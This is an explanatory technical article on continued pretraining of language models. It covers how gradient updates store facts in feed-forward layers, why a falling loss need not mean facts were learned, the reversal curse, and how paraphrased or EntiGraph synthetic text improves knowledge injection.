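# Continued Pretraining on New Documents: How It Adds Knowledge to a Language Model and Why It Erodes Other Abilities

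## What does it mean to continue pretraining on a new document?

Continued pretraining means training an already trained language model on new text, using its original training method. People use it to update a model, adapt it to a field such as law or medicine, or teach it the contents of particular documents. According to *Self-Tuning* (2024), it is the primary research approach to adding new knowledge to a language model.

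A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Tokens are words, parts of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Pretraining trains the model on this one task with an enormous amount of text, and the model learns facts in the process. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that names the author of "A Room of One's Own". A model that gets better at predicting the last words, "Virginia Woolf", has learned who wrote the book. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the right answer at every position.

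The measure of error is the next-token loss. For a text made of tokens x₁ to xₙ it is

L = − Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

At each position, the model gives a probability to the token that actually comes next, based on all the true tokens before it. The loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of these probabilities. Many programs divide this sum by the number of tokens, which changes only the scale. A token that the model predicted with certainty adds nothing. Suppose the text is "Adam Jacobson was born in the U.S." and, treating "U.S." as one token, the model gives it a probability of 0.05. That position adds about 3.0 to the loss. If training raises the probability to 0.9, the position adds about 0.1. The first token has nothing before it, and *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) describes the usual fix, a special marker at the start of every document from which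 the model predicts the first real token.

The loss covers every token, and "was", "born" and "in" count as much as "U.S.", even though a reader would say the only new information in the sentence is the link between a man and a country.

A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it, about a billion in the small models that many of these experiments use. The gradient of the loss is a list, with one entry per parameter, of how fast the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. One gradient step moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss:

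new parameters = old parameters − learning rate × gradient

The learning rate sets the size of each step, although in practice an optimiser rescales the gradient first. Many of the method's problems arise because the formula includes only the new text and has no term to preserve whatever else depends on the same parameters.

Most of the parameters are in a stack of layers. Nearly all current language models are transformers, and Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, give 12 to 96 or more layers as the usual range. Each token enters the first layer as a list of numbers, and every layer updates the list by adding to its numbers. A layer has two main parts. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, which is how the list for "born" can reflect that the sentence is about Adam Jacobson. The feed-forward part, also called the feed-forward layer, then processes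 each position separately. It multiplies the list by one weight matrix, applies a simple non-linear function and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Researchers think this part holds much of a model's factual knowledge. After the last layer, the model turns the final list into probabilities for the next token.

A model that has only been pretrained is called a base model. It continues text, so it may follow a question with an answer or with more questions. To turn it into an assistant, developers usually train it further on instructions paired with good responses (instruction tuning), and then on people's preferences between responses. The distinction matters because continued pretraining uses plain text, while researchers test the result by asking questions. A base model may fail such a test because it has not learned the fact or because it has not learned to answer questions. An instruction-tuned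 model has learned to answer questions, but further training on plain text might damage that ability.

The amount of new text used in "continued pretraining" can also range from about ten tokens, as in the sentence about Adam Jacobson, to billions. Jurafsky and Martin use the term for training on data from a new domain or language as if it came at the end of the original pretraining data. In *Towards Continual Knowledge Learning of Language Models*, Jang, Ye and colleagues used 221,779 recent news articles, or about 168 million tokens. Original pretraining corpora are much larger. C4, a cleaned collection of English web pages, has 156 billion tokens, and the open corpus Dolma has three trillion.

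A single document differs from a large corpus in more than size. A large corpus tends to state the same fact many times, in different words and contexts, whereas a single document usually states it once. *KItCAT* (Pulivarthi, Bhushan and colleagues, 2026) argues that continued pretraining has trouble robustly storing facts from manuals and technical documents because the text seldom repeats them. One crude remedy is to train on the same text repeatedly. In the experiments of *Bidirectional LMs are Better Knowledge Memorizers?* (2025), the training data contains several copies of each passage, which gives the model more practice on one wording but none on any other.

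### One sentence, start to finish

Adam Jacobson is a fictional person whom Liu, Durrett and Choi (2025) invented for *PropMEND* so that no model could have read about him. In their full text, he also spent most of his adult life in South Korea and retired to China, but its first sentence is enough to follow the procedure.

They started with small base models, including the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, and lightly trained each on trivia questions so that it would give short answers. Without this step, a base model can ramble even when it knows the answer. They then continued pretraining on the new text for four gradient steps, with a learning rate that started at 0.00001 and gradually decreased. They stopped at four because further steps lowered the loss only marginally. The data for this second stage contained no questions, paraphrases or reminders of other facts.

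They ran this in two versions. A full update can change every parameter of the model. A middle-upper-layer update can change only the parameters in a band of layers between the middle and the top, in this case layers 10 to 12, counting from 0 at the bottom to 15 at the top. Both versions use the same loss, computed from the whole network's prediction, but the middle-upper-layer update applies the gradient only to parameters in the band.

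Liu and colleagues then asked the updated model questions without showing it the text again, so anything it had gained from the text had to come from its parameters. Each trial added one text to the original model, which is a much gentler test than adding a thousand texts in a row. They say they did not study repeated updates.

### What the tests measure

A good result has several parts, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

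| Measure | What it means | Sample question | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | How often the updated model correctly answers questions that depend on the new text | What is the capital of the country that Adam Jacobson was born in? | Washington, D.C. |
| Verbatim question | A question whose answer appears word for word in the training text | In which country was Adam Jacobson born? | The U.S. |
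| Propagation | Use of the new fact to answer questions that also need other knowledge | What is the currency of the country that Adam Jacobson was born in? | The U.S. dollar |
| Specificity | How often the updated model still correctly answers questions whose answers the new text should not change | What is the currency of the U.S.? | The U.S. dollar |
| General abilities | Performance on benchmarks unrelated to the new text, such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge | How many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100? | 76 |

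Efficacy covers both verbatim and non-verbatim questions, so a single score can hide whether a model can use a new fact or only repeat it. A model that has only become more likely to produce "U.S." whenever the name Adam Jacobson comes up will pass the verbatim question. The currency question is non-verbatim because its answer doesn't appear in the text, so the model has to combine the new fact with something it learned earlier. Liu and colleagues found that in RippleEdit, an existing set of tests for how a changed fact affects related ones, 31.9% of the questions had answers that appeared in the new sentence itself. They therefore score verbatim and non-verbatim questions separately.

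The line between verbatim questions and propagation is not entirely clear. One RippleEdit example gives the musician Prince an invented brother, Nicholas Carminowe, and then asks for the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records. Answering by propagation requires knowing that Prince founded the label, but a model that had started to repeat the name from the new sentence at any mention of siblings would also be marked correct. Non-verbatim questions are therefore more reliable evidence of propagation.

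Specificity questions can be closely or distantly related to the new fact. When the new fact is that Prince has another brother, one closely related question is who his mother is, and another tests whether the model still lists his real sister, Tyka Nelson, among his siblings. For Adam Jacobson, Liu and colleagues ask the second half of the propagation question on its own: what is the currency of the United States? If the updated model gets this right but the full propagation question wrong, it has kept the old fact and failed to connect the new one to it. If it gets both wrong, the training may have damaged the knowledge that propagation needs.

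Neither score means much without the score before training. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters answered 8.0% of Liu and colleagues' questions about invented people and companies correctly before training on any text about them, presumably because some answers are easy to guess. Starting specificity varies far more. RippleEdit asks about many obscure people, and the small Llama model began with only 27.7% of its non-verbatim specificity questions right. On the questions that Liu and colleagues wrote about famous people, countries and events, the Qwen model began at 91.2%, after brief training on questions of that type. A specificity of 26% after training could therefore mean that a model kept nearly all of its earlier ability to answer these questions or lost most of it.

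Specificity covers particular facts, usually ones with some connection to the new text, so measuring general abilities requires a different test. A benchmark like MMLU tests whether the model can still do a wide range of work unrelated to that text. MMLU, the source of the sample question in the table, has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 areas, including medicine, law, mathematics and computer science.

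A method can preserve a model's stored facts but damage its general abilities, or the reverse. After training on the Jacobson sentence, a model might still name the currency of the United States, a fact of one or two tokens that appeared thousands of times in its earlier training data, but be worse at arithmetic with many steps, where one small error makes the answer wrong. Or its benchmark average may hardly change while it starts to place other people's births in the U.S., because no benchmark question asks about those people. Studies have tended to measure only one of these effects at a time. Liu and colleagues observe that studies of forgetting mostly measure performance on tasks rather than changes in stored facts. Their own experiments measure stored facts but include no benchmark of general abilities, so a good specificity score in their results doesn't show whether the model got worse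 at mathematics, for example.

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier knowledge or ability caused by training on new data. The name comes from McCloskey and Cohen (1989), in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, who taught a small neural network 17 sums involving the number one and then 17 involving the number two. Its accuracy on the first set fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the second, and to zero by the fifteenth (French, 1999, *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks*).

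### Why it is the baseline

Continued pretraining needs only the document and the training program that produced the model in the first place. Nobody has to write questions, generate paraphrases, divide the document into separate facts or build a second network. That makes it the natural thing to try first, and a more elaborate method has to beat it to justify the extra work. (It is simple, which is different from cheap: a full update has to compute and store a gradient for every parameter.)

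Researchers compare continued pretraining with two alternatives. The first is to put the text in the prompt, as Liu and colleagues do by placing "Imagine that" and the new fact before each question. This leaves the parameters unchanged, so the model forgets nothing, but every prompt has to include the text, which takes up space. Prompting also shows what could be done with the fact if the model had fully learned it. *Can LMs Learn New Entities from Descriptions?* (Onoe, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses prompting this way, as a standard that training methods should reach but mostly did not.

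The second alternative is knowledge editing, which computes a change to selected weights so that the model gives a new answer to a particular question. MEMIT solves an optimisation problem to find new values for weights in a few feed-forward layers, using statistics gathered beforehand from a reference corpus. MEND trains a separate network in advance to convert an ordinary gradient into a more targeted one. Both methods require each fact to be written as a prompt and its answer, so Liu and colleagues had to split Adam Jacobson's three-sentence biography into three statements, such as "Adam Jacobson was born in" with the answer "the U.S."

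Updating only the middle-upper layers resembles knowledge editing, which also changes only chosen weights. It still counts as continued pretraining because the model trains on the raw document and the update uses the plain gradient of the next-token loss.

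## How does training on a text store its facts in the weights?

Most of a transformer's computation is multiplying lists of numbers by weight matrices, so we can start with how one gradient step changes one matrix.

Call the matrix W, and let h be the list of numbers (the vector) that reaches it at some token. The matrix turns h into an output, Wh, and the rest of the network turns that output into a prediction. The training program compares the prediction with the token that actually comes next and works backwards through the layers. For this matrix it computes an error signal d, which has one number for each entry of the output: how fast the loss would rise if that entry went up. The gradient for the whole matrix is then

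gradient = d hᵀ

This is the outer product of d and h, a grid whose entry in row i and column j is dᵢ times hⱼ. Every row is a multiple of h, so the matrix has rank one. *Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) proves that the gradient from n tokens is a sum of n outer products, one per token, and so has rank at most n. One plain gradient step on the ten or so tokens about Adam Jacobson therefore adds a matrix of rank at most about ten, even if W has thousands of rows.

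With a learning rate of η, a step on a single token gives

new W = W − η d hᵀ

If some vector q reaches the matrix later, the output is

(new W) q = W q − η (h · q) d

The dot product h · q multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds the results. It is large when q points the same way as h and zero when they are at right angles. The output therefore shifts in the direction that lowers the loss on the training text, and it shifts more when the new input is more like the old one.

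### A worked example

Suppose a tiny model can produce only two tokens, "U.S." and "China", and its last matrix, W, outputs a score for each. The rows of W are (1, 0) and (0, 1). After "Adam Jacobson was born in the", the vector h is (1, 2).

1. The output Wh is (1, 2). To get probabilities, the model takes the exponential of each score and divides by the total, which gives 0.27 for "U.S." and 0.73 for "China".
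2. The error signal is the probability minus 1 for the right token and the probability itself for the wrong one, so d = (−0.73, 0.73).
3. The gradient d hᵀ has the rows (−0.73, −1.46) and (0.73, 1.46).
4. With a learning rate of 0.1, the new W has the rows (1.07, 0.15) and (−0.07, 0.85).
5. The same h now gives (1.37, 1.63), and the probability of "U.S." is 0.43.

No entry in the new matrix stands for Adam Jacobson. The fact exists only as a changed response to inputs like h. A question about his birthplace uses different words and produces a different vector. If that vector is (1, 1), the two scores each move by 0.22 instead of 0.37. If it is (2, −1), its dot product with h is zero and they don't move at all, so the model would have learned the sentence without being any better at the question. (Vectors for other people and places can resemble h too, which is how an update can disturb facts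 that the text never mentions.)

In a real model, most matrices are deep inside the network, so their outputs are not token scores and d comes from the layers above. All the matrices also change at once, so h is slightly different at the next step. The arithmetic for one matrix still holds over a whole training run. In *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022) write a trained matrix as its initial values plus one outer product for every training input it received, a result they trace to the 1960s. The matrix's output for a new input is what the initial weights would give plus all the past corrections, each weighted by how closely the new input matches the one that produced the correction.

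*Nested Learning* (2025) therefore describes such a layer as a memory that links each input to the error in the resulting prediction. This is why some tokens change the weights more than others. When the model gives "U.S." a probability of 0.05, the error signal for that token's score is −0.95. Once the probability reaches 0.9, the signal is only −0.1, so the weight updates are smaller. Words that the model already predicts well, like the "in" after "born", change the weights very little.

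Adam, the usual optimiser, rescales each parameter's step separately, so the actual weight change is generally no longer a simple sum of outer products. The choice of optimiser can also affect which facts a model learns. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning*, studied Muon, a newer optimiser that takes equal-sized steps along the independent directions in a gradient, so frequent facts dominate less. In a test of factual knowledge, both optimisers did well on frequent items, but Muon did better on rare ones.

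### Feed-forward layers as memories

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, proposed a way to read them. Each row of the first matrix is a key kᵢ, and the matching row of the second matrix is a value vᵢ. Leaving out a constant term, the layer computes

output = Σᵢ f(h · kᵢ) vᵢ

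where f replaces negative numbers with zero. The layer compares the input with every key and adds up the values, weighted by how well their keys match.

Geva and colleagues tested this on a 16-layer model with 4,096 keys per layer. For 160 random keys, they found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most strongly and asked graduate students to look for patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every key. Keys in the lower layers mostly responded to surface features, such as text ending in "substitutes", while keys in the upper layers responded more to topics, such as television shows. The researchers then checked whether the word a value favoured most was the one that came next in its key's strongest example. In the top six layers, this was true for up to 3.5% of pairs, which is low but well above the 0.0004% expected by chance.

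Katz and colleagues connect this reading to the gradient step. The step adds copies of h to some keys in the first matrix and subtracts them from others, which changes how strongly a similar input will activate those keys. It also moves values in the second matrix towards the token that should have come next. They call this "imprint and shift".

A simpler version of the memory view treats each fact as a key paired with a stored item. The key is now a vector k, the model's internal representation of the subject, which forms by the last token of the subject's name. The stored item is a direction u that raises the answer's score. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) write the whole store as a sum of terms u kᵀ, one per fact. Training on a new fact adds approximately η (u − ū) kᵀ, where ū is the average answer direction under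 the model's current prediction. This is the update from the worked example with each part named.

The same study has some of the most direct evidence that new facts are stored in the feed-forward layers. Kaplan and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on 8,000 questions it could already answer and 8,000 it could not. When they let only the attention layers change, the model learned 1.0% of the new facts. It learned 94.1% when only the feed-forward layers could change, and 94.6% when all the weights could. But they trained on questions paired with answers, so the exact figures may not carry over to continued pretraining on plain text.

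A layer usually combines many key-value pairs to produce its output. In Geva and colleagues' model, a typical input activated between 10% and 50% of a layer's keys. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-scoring token was not the top-scoring token of any single value. These results fit poorly with the stronger claim that a small group of neurons holds a fact, such as Ottawa being the capital of Canada. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) calls that claim ambitious.

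Where a model stores facts is also less settled than the memory view suggests. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) scrambled the subject of a factual prompt, then restored one component at a time to see which brought back the right answer. Early feed-forward layers mattered most in GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B. Early attention layers mattered most in Qwen-2.5-1.5B, although cutting them out in one follow-up test had little effect. The same Qwen model learned almost no new facts when Kaplan and colleagues trained only its attention layers.

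These results can both be right, because the parts of a model needed to recall a fact may differ from the parts where training can best write one. In support of this, *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that tracing where a model stores a fact did not help identify the best feed-forward layer to edit to replace it.

### What repeated exposure does

One step usually changes a probability only a little, and models learn most facts over many encounters. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) tracked this step by step. They resumed pretraining on partly trained versions of OLMo, an open model with public training data, and added 120 invented passages, such as an account of the fortieth government of Mars. They included 40 of the passages once, 40 of them ten times in identical words, and 40 of them ten times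 in different paraphrases, with 100 training steps between exposures. Ordinary pretraining text filled the rest of every batch.

They measured the log probability of the last few words of test sentences. Some sentences came straight from the passage, some were paraphrases, and some required combining several of its statements. After each exposure to the passage, the log probability jumped for all three kinds, most for exact sentences and least for combinations. It peaked several steps later, because the optimiser spreads each gradient over the steps that follow, and then began to fall.

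The fading was quick at first and then slower. The share of the gain that remained fell roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps:

change in share retained ≈ −a log(t₂ / t₁)

In the middle checkpoint of the 7-billion-parameter model, a was 0.25 for exact sentences from identically repeated passages and 0.21 for paraphrased passages. The reported values fit base-10 logarithms, so an a of 0.25 means the model lost about a quarter of the original gain each time the number of steps grew tenfold. Identical repetition gave larger jumps but faster forgetting, and by step 2,000 the two methods had reached similar levels.

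The jumps were larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one, but no larger after 1.5 trillion tokens of pretraining than after 170 billion. Chang and colleagues suggest that longer pretraining helps mainly because it exposes the model to more facts more often, and each exposure adds to what remains from the last.

Smaller batches produced bigger jumps and faster forgetting. If the fitted lines are extended to zero, the gain from identical repetition would disappear after about 105 billion tokens with the normal batch of 2,048 sequences, and after about 2.8 billion with a batch of 128. Most of this difference arises because the small batch has a sixteenth as many tokens. Counted in steps, the figures are about 25,000 and 11,000. Both are long extrapolations from runs that continued for only 1,500 steps after the last exposure, and the small-batch runs also restarted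 the optimiser. It is still plausible that gains never accumulate when a model forgets a fact before seeing it again, which could explain why models know so little about obscure subjects.

When continued pretraining uses a single document, however, the exposures follow one another with nothing in between. Gains can build up quickly, and this kind of fading starts only if training then moves on to other text. Chang and colleagues also didn't test whether the model could produce the facts in an answer, so the jumps they measured show progress towards learning a fact but not when the model knows it.

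### Stages of learning

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models from scratch on invented biographies, each giving a person's birthplace, university, employer and so on. They tested the models on wordings they had not seen for that person, so repeating a memorised sentence wouldn't help. Learning went through three stages:

- The model first learned which answers were common overall, for example which cities often appear as birthplaces.
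- Its performance then stopped improving, at the level of a perfect guesser who knows nothing about any individual. The length of this plateau was almost proportional to the number of people in the data.
- Finally, it began to link particular people to their details.

During the plateau, the model was learning where to direct its attention. For the model to store that James Frida Zhu comes from Shanghai, the error signal at "Shanghai" has to reach the position where the model has combined the parts of his name. In the worked example, this means pairing d with the right h. Until the attention layers learn that connection, the error spreads over irrelevant words. When Zucchet and colleagues gave a new model the attention patterns of a fully trained one, the plateau disappeared.

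A pretrained model already has these connections, and they changed very little when Zucchet and colleagues trained it on facts about new people. Learning was still slow. As soon as a model had learned facts about some people, it also became overconfident about people it had not been trained on, so it had to correct wrong predictions as well as learn right answers. The model also quickly lost much of what it had learned about the original people.

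### Why a falling loss does not show that facts were learned

In the first of these stages, the loss falls although the model has learned nothing about any individual. A model trained on a real document can also lower the loss by learning the document's style, phrasing and common words. Even a lower loss on the factual words themselves shows only that the model predicts them better after the words that come before them in the document, and a question gives the model a different input.

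Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi (2026), in *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?*, measured the gap by asking factual questions during training. They chose 100 people and places, collected 9,171 Wikipedia pages about them from OLMo's pretraining data, and replaced each page with its latest version, so the style was familiar and only the content had changed. They trained three instruction-tuned models for ten epochs (passes through the data) and asked ten questions about each person or place after every epoch. They scored factual recall as the share of the words in the correct answer that appeared in the model's answer. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so it falls whenever the loss does.

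| Model | Recall before training | Perplexity, epoch 2 | Recall, epoch 2 | Perplexity, epoch 10 | Recall, epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | 41% | 8.28 | 45% | 7.65 | 35% |
| Llama 1B | 30% | 11.66 | 35% | 10.30 | 40% |
| Llama 8B | 52% | 7.16 | 52% | 5.56 | 51% |

Perplexity improved in all three models, but recall fell in one, rose in another and barely changed in the third. Choosing the OLMo checkpoint with the lowest loss would have given a model that answered worse than it did before this training. OLMo scored at least 60% on 17 of the 100 people and places before training, on 27 at epoch 2 and on 13 by epoch 10.

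More training did not help. Mousavi and colleagues trained the small Llama model for 100 epochs on only the 100 main pages. Recall peaked at 37–38% between epochs 3 and 5, then dropped to 20–23%, well below where it started. Meanwhile, perplexity fell and levelled off. The documents did contain the answers. With the right page in the prompt, OLMo scored 64% on frequently mentioned subjects and 61% on rarer ones, compared with 56% and 42% for its best trained checkpoint.

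The study is weaker evidence about how well continued pretraining can store facts. Mousavi and colleagues used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small low-rank addition to the weight matrices, on only two of the matrices in each attention layer. Kaplan and colleagues' results suggest that those matrices are a poor place to store new facts, although the small Llama model did gain ten points this way. Some of the lost recall may also come from damage to the instruction-tuned models' ability to answer questions.

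The loss did not reveal either problem, so it is an unreliable measure of learning. Mousavi and colleagues recommend testing the model on questions to decide when to stop training. Liu and colleagues relied on the loss to decide when to stop for Adam Jacobson, so their stopping rule cannot show whether the model was then at its best on questions about him.

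## What can a model do with a document it has been trained on?

A model that has trained on a document for long enough can usually continue its sentences word for word, but it can still fail simple questions about what they say. Two groups of researchers showed this in September 2023 using invented facts.

### Facts that work in only one direction

Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, trained GPT-3 models on one-sentence statements about fictional celebrities. In one set of 30 facts the name came first, as in "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". In another set of 30 the description came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". The training data included 30 paraphrases of each fact, all in the same order as the original. It also included 30 other facts in both orders, to give the models a chance to learn that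 such statements can be turned round. The researchers then asked about the one-way facts in new wordings. The largest model, with 175 billion parameters, gave these results:

| Order in the training text | Correct when the question has the same order | Correct when the question reverses it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

(The 50% is partly a matter of scoring, since a long description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name.)

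A model that scores zero could still have partly learned the answer, so Berglund and colleagues also looked at probabilities. When given the description of a celebrity from the name-first set, the models assigned the right name no more probability than a random name from the same set. This was true of every GPT-3 size they tried, from 350 million parameters up. Reverse accuracy was also near zero in a 7-billion-parameter Llama model, and making the dataset more than ten times larger did not improve it. The models could reverse a statement when it was in the prompt, so they were able to make the inference, but training on a statement did not teach them its reverse.

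The memory view of feed-forward layers suggests why. Training on the sentence about Daphne Barrington adds a term in which the key k represents her name and the direction u raises the words of her description. A question about who directed the film supplies a different key and needs a direction that raises "Daphne Barrington", but the update has not created that pair. Berglund and colleagues sketch much the same explanation without testing it. They suggest that the gradient depends only on predicting the second half of the sentence from the first, not on any later need to predict the first half from the second.

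If that is right, a different training objective should change the result, and it does. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, which learns by filling in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal test where Llama scored 0%. Training Llama with a modified objective raised its score by about 70 points. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues kept next-token prediction but used every text twice, once as written and once with the word order reversed and names left intact. This also greatly improved results on reversal tasks.

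Something similar seems to happen with real facts. GPT-4 could name a famous person's parent 79% of the time. It could say, for example, that Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer. When Berglund and colleagues asked it for the child in each of the 1,573 pairs it had produced, it answered correctly only 33% of the time. They suspect that text about these families usually starts from the famous child, but they couldn't inspect GPT-4's training data, so this is weaker evidence than the experiment with invented people.

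A large corpus will often state a well-known fact in both orders, "A is B" and "B is A", but a single manual or news report usually states a fact in only one. After continued pretraining on a document that says only "A is B", the model may be able to answer questions that give A and ask for B, but not the reverse.

### Why one wording ties a fact to one kind of prompt

Word order is one case of a broader problem. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained small models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each biography gave a person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and place of work in six sentences. They then trained the models to answer questions about half of the people and tested them on the other half. The training included no questions about the second half, so the models could answer correctly only by using what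 they had learned from the biographies.

With one biography per person, the model predicted the first token of each detail with more than 99% accuracy when it had the biography up to that point. It answered 9.7% of the questions. Neither a larger model nor 1,350 passes through the data solved the problem. More varied biographies did:

| Biographies of each person in the training data | Questions answered correctly |
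|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| Five different wordings, in a fixed order | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five different wordings, in random orders | 96.6% |

To find out what the variety had changed, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each detail from the model's internal vectors at different points in a biography. After training on single biographies, a classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until the words just before the employer's name, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to all the preceding details together rather than to the person. It had learned that someone with this name, born on this date in this town, who studied this subject at this university, works for Meta. After training on five shuffled versions of each biography, the classifier was almost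 always right as soon as the person's name had appeared.

This fits how a gradient step works, since a correction carries over only to similar inputs. When the model is trained to predict the employer's name, its input reflects several sentences of biography. A question contains only the person's name, so its vector may have little in common with that input. When the biography's wording and order vary, the person's name is the main thing all the training inputs share, so the corrections build up on the name.

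The model trained on single biographies got 33% of the birth-date questions right, far more than for the other five details. The birth date always came straight after the name.

These models had trained only on biographies and questions, so a model with ordinary pretraining might do better. Two of Allen-Zhu and Li's other results suggest this. Including varied biographies of some people ("celebrities") also raised accuracy on people with only one biography each, and ordinary pretraining data includes many texts about real celebrities. It also helped to mix the questions about half the people into training from the start. The model then correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the rest, even with a single biography of each. Instruction-tuned models have already been trained to answer questions, although Allen-Zhu and Li found that the model in this experiment first learned facts from the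 questions and only later connected them to the biographies.

### A test on recent news

In *Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime*, Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues (2025) tested Llama-2-7B-chat, an instruction-tuned model whose training data ends in September 2022, on 117 world news articles from 2023 and 2024. GPT-4o wrote four questions about each article, 468 in all, and a language model judged the answers against reference answers.

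They trained the model for two epochs with a learning rate of 0.00005, which rose throughout the first epoch and fell throughout the second. Besides training on the unmodified articles, they tried adding up to 40 rounds of synthetic text:

- **Paraphrases:** one prompt asked a language model to reword the article at about the same length.
- **Varied rewriting:** four prompts asked for a version simple enough for a toddler, one in the style of Wikipedia, one in terse and difficult prose, and a set of questions and answers.
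- **Synthetic instructions:** a specialised model turned each article into instructions with responses.

For comparison, they also tried retrieval, which leaves the model unchanged and searches the articles for text to put in the prompt. One version retrieved the best-matching article, and the other retrieved the five best chunks of 512 tokens. To check for forgetting, they averaged accuracy over seven control benchmarks of common sense, science and reading comprehension: OpenBookQA, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, WinoGrande, HellaSwag, PIQA and BoolQ.

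Abonizio and colleagues plot their accuracies as curves without listing the percentages, but the order is clear:

| Method | Questions about the news | Average on the control benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieving a whole article | Almost as good as being given the right article | Fell more than with any training method except synthetic instructions |
| Varied rewriting, all four prompts | A few points below the right article | Rose with a little training, then tended to fall as text was added |
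| Retrieving five chunks | Well below whole-article retrieval | Fell, like whole-article retrieval |
| Varied rewriting without questions and answers | Close to chunk retrieval | Similar to all four prompts |
| Paraphrases | Close to chunk retrieval | Went up and down with no clear trend |
| Unmodified articles | A modest gain over no training | Rose |
| Synthetic instructions | About the same as unmodified articles | Largest fall |

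The model learned little from the unmodified articles, but its accuracy rose steadily as Abonizio and colleagues added paraphrases or rewritten versions. Without the question-and-answer prompt, the three remaining styles of rewriting did about as well as plain paraphrases, so most of the advantage came from training on questions. This is a narrower finding than their conclusion that several kinds of prompt work better than one. GPT-4o wrote both the test questions and many of the synthetic ones, and although none were identical, some may have been close. Dropping the question-and-answer prompt reduced accuracy much less when the Llama model had written the synthetic text itself. Which of the two models wrote the paraphrases made no significant difference.

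The amount of training also differed. Two epochs on the 117 unmodified articles, in batches of eight, took about 30 steps. Adding 40 paraphrases of each article made the dataset about 41 times as large. No run repeated the original articles for equally long, so the results don't separate the effect of new wording from that of more steps. Other experiments suggest that wording matters. Allen-Zhu and Li's models failed after hundreds of passes over single biographies, and the small Llama model that Mousavi and colleagues trained for 100 epochs on Wikipedia pages ended up worse than it began.

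The control results also need careful interpretation. The early rise, which appeared on every benchmark except BoolQ and WinoGrande, surprised Abonizio and colleagues. They suggest that it may come from the scoring method, which compares the probabilities of the answer options and may favour base models. A little next-token training could make a chat model behave more like a base model and so raise its score without improving any ability. In the retrieval tests, the researchers put retrieved news before every benchmark question, even those about science or common sense, and scores fell because the irrelevant text apparently interfered with the model's answers. This was not forgetting, since the model's parameters had not changed and its scores would recover without the retrieved text.

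### Turning a small collection into a large one

Paraphrasing keeps the same facts in roughly the same relations to one another. Yang, Band and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic continued pretraining*, looked for a way to generate more variety from a small collection. They compare it to learning linear algebra, which a model meets in lecture notes, forum discussions and computer code as well as in textbooks. A new field with a handful of textbooks has none of this surrounding material, so they had a language model write it. Their method, EntiGraph, works in three steps:

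1. A language model reads a document and lists its important entities: people, places, concepts and so on.
2. For each pair and each group of three entities, the model receives the document again and writes a text about how they are related in it.
3. The researchers continue pretraining the target model on all of these texts.

Adam Jacobson's short biography has four obvious entities: Jacobson, the U.S., South Korea and China. They form six pairs and four groups of three, so EntiGraph would generate ten texts. The text about China and Jacobson might begin with China and then explain that he retired there, adding the reverse order missing from the original. The number of combinations grows quickly with the number of entities. Thirty entities form 435 pairs and 4,060 groups of three.

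Yang and colleagues applied this to 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. GPT-4 wrote 455 million tokens about them, roughly 350 times as much text. The researchers trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model on this generated text for two epochs, mixed with some general web text. They then asked the model 4,609 multiple-choice questions without showing it the sources. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%.

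| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B before training | 39.49% |
| After training on the original texts | 38.15% |
| After training on the EntiGraph texts | 56.22% |
| Before training, with retrieval | 60.35% |
| After training on the EntiGraph texts, with retrieval | 62.60% |

Training on the original texts made the model slightly worse, even though the researchers had tuned the number of epochs and the share of general text for this training. They suggest that heavy training on such a narrow collection may have harmed the model's general command of English, and that the texts varied too little to teach it much.

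With EntiGraph, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of synthetic tokens, so each doubling of the text added about the same number of points. Accuracy rose more slowly with paraphrases in three styles. Yang and colleagues stopped generating paraphrases at 38 million tokens, when the gap was already clear, so we don't know what accuracy they would have produced at the full 455 million.

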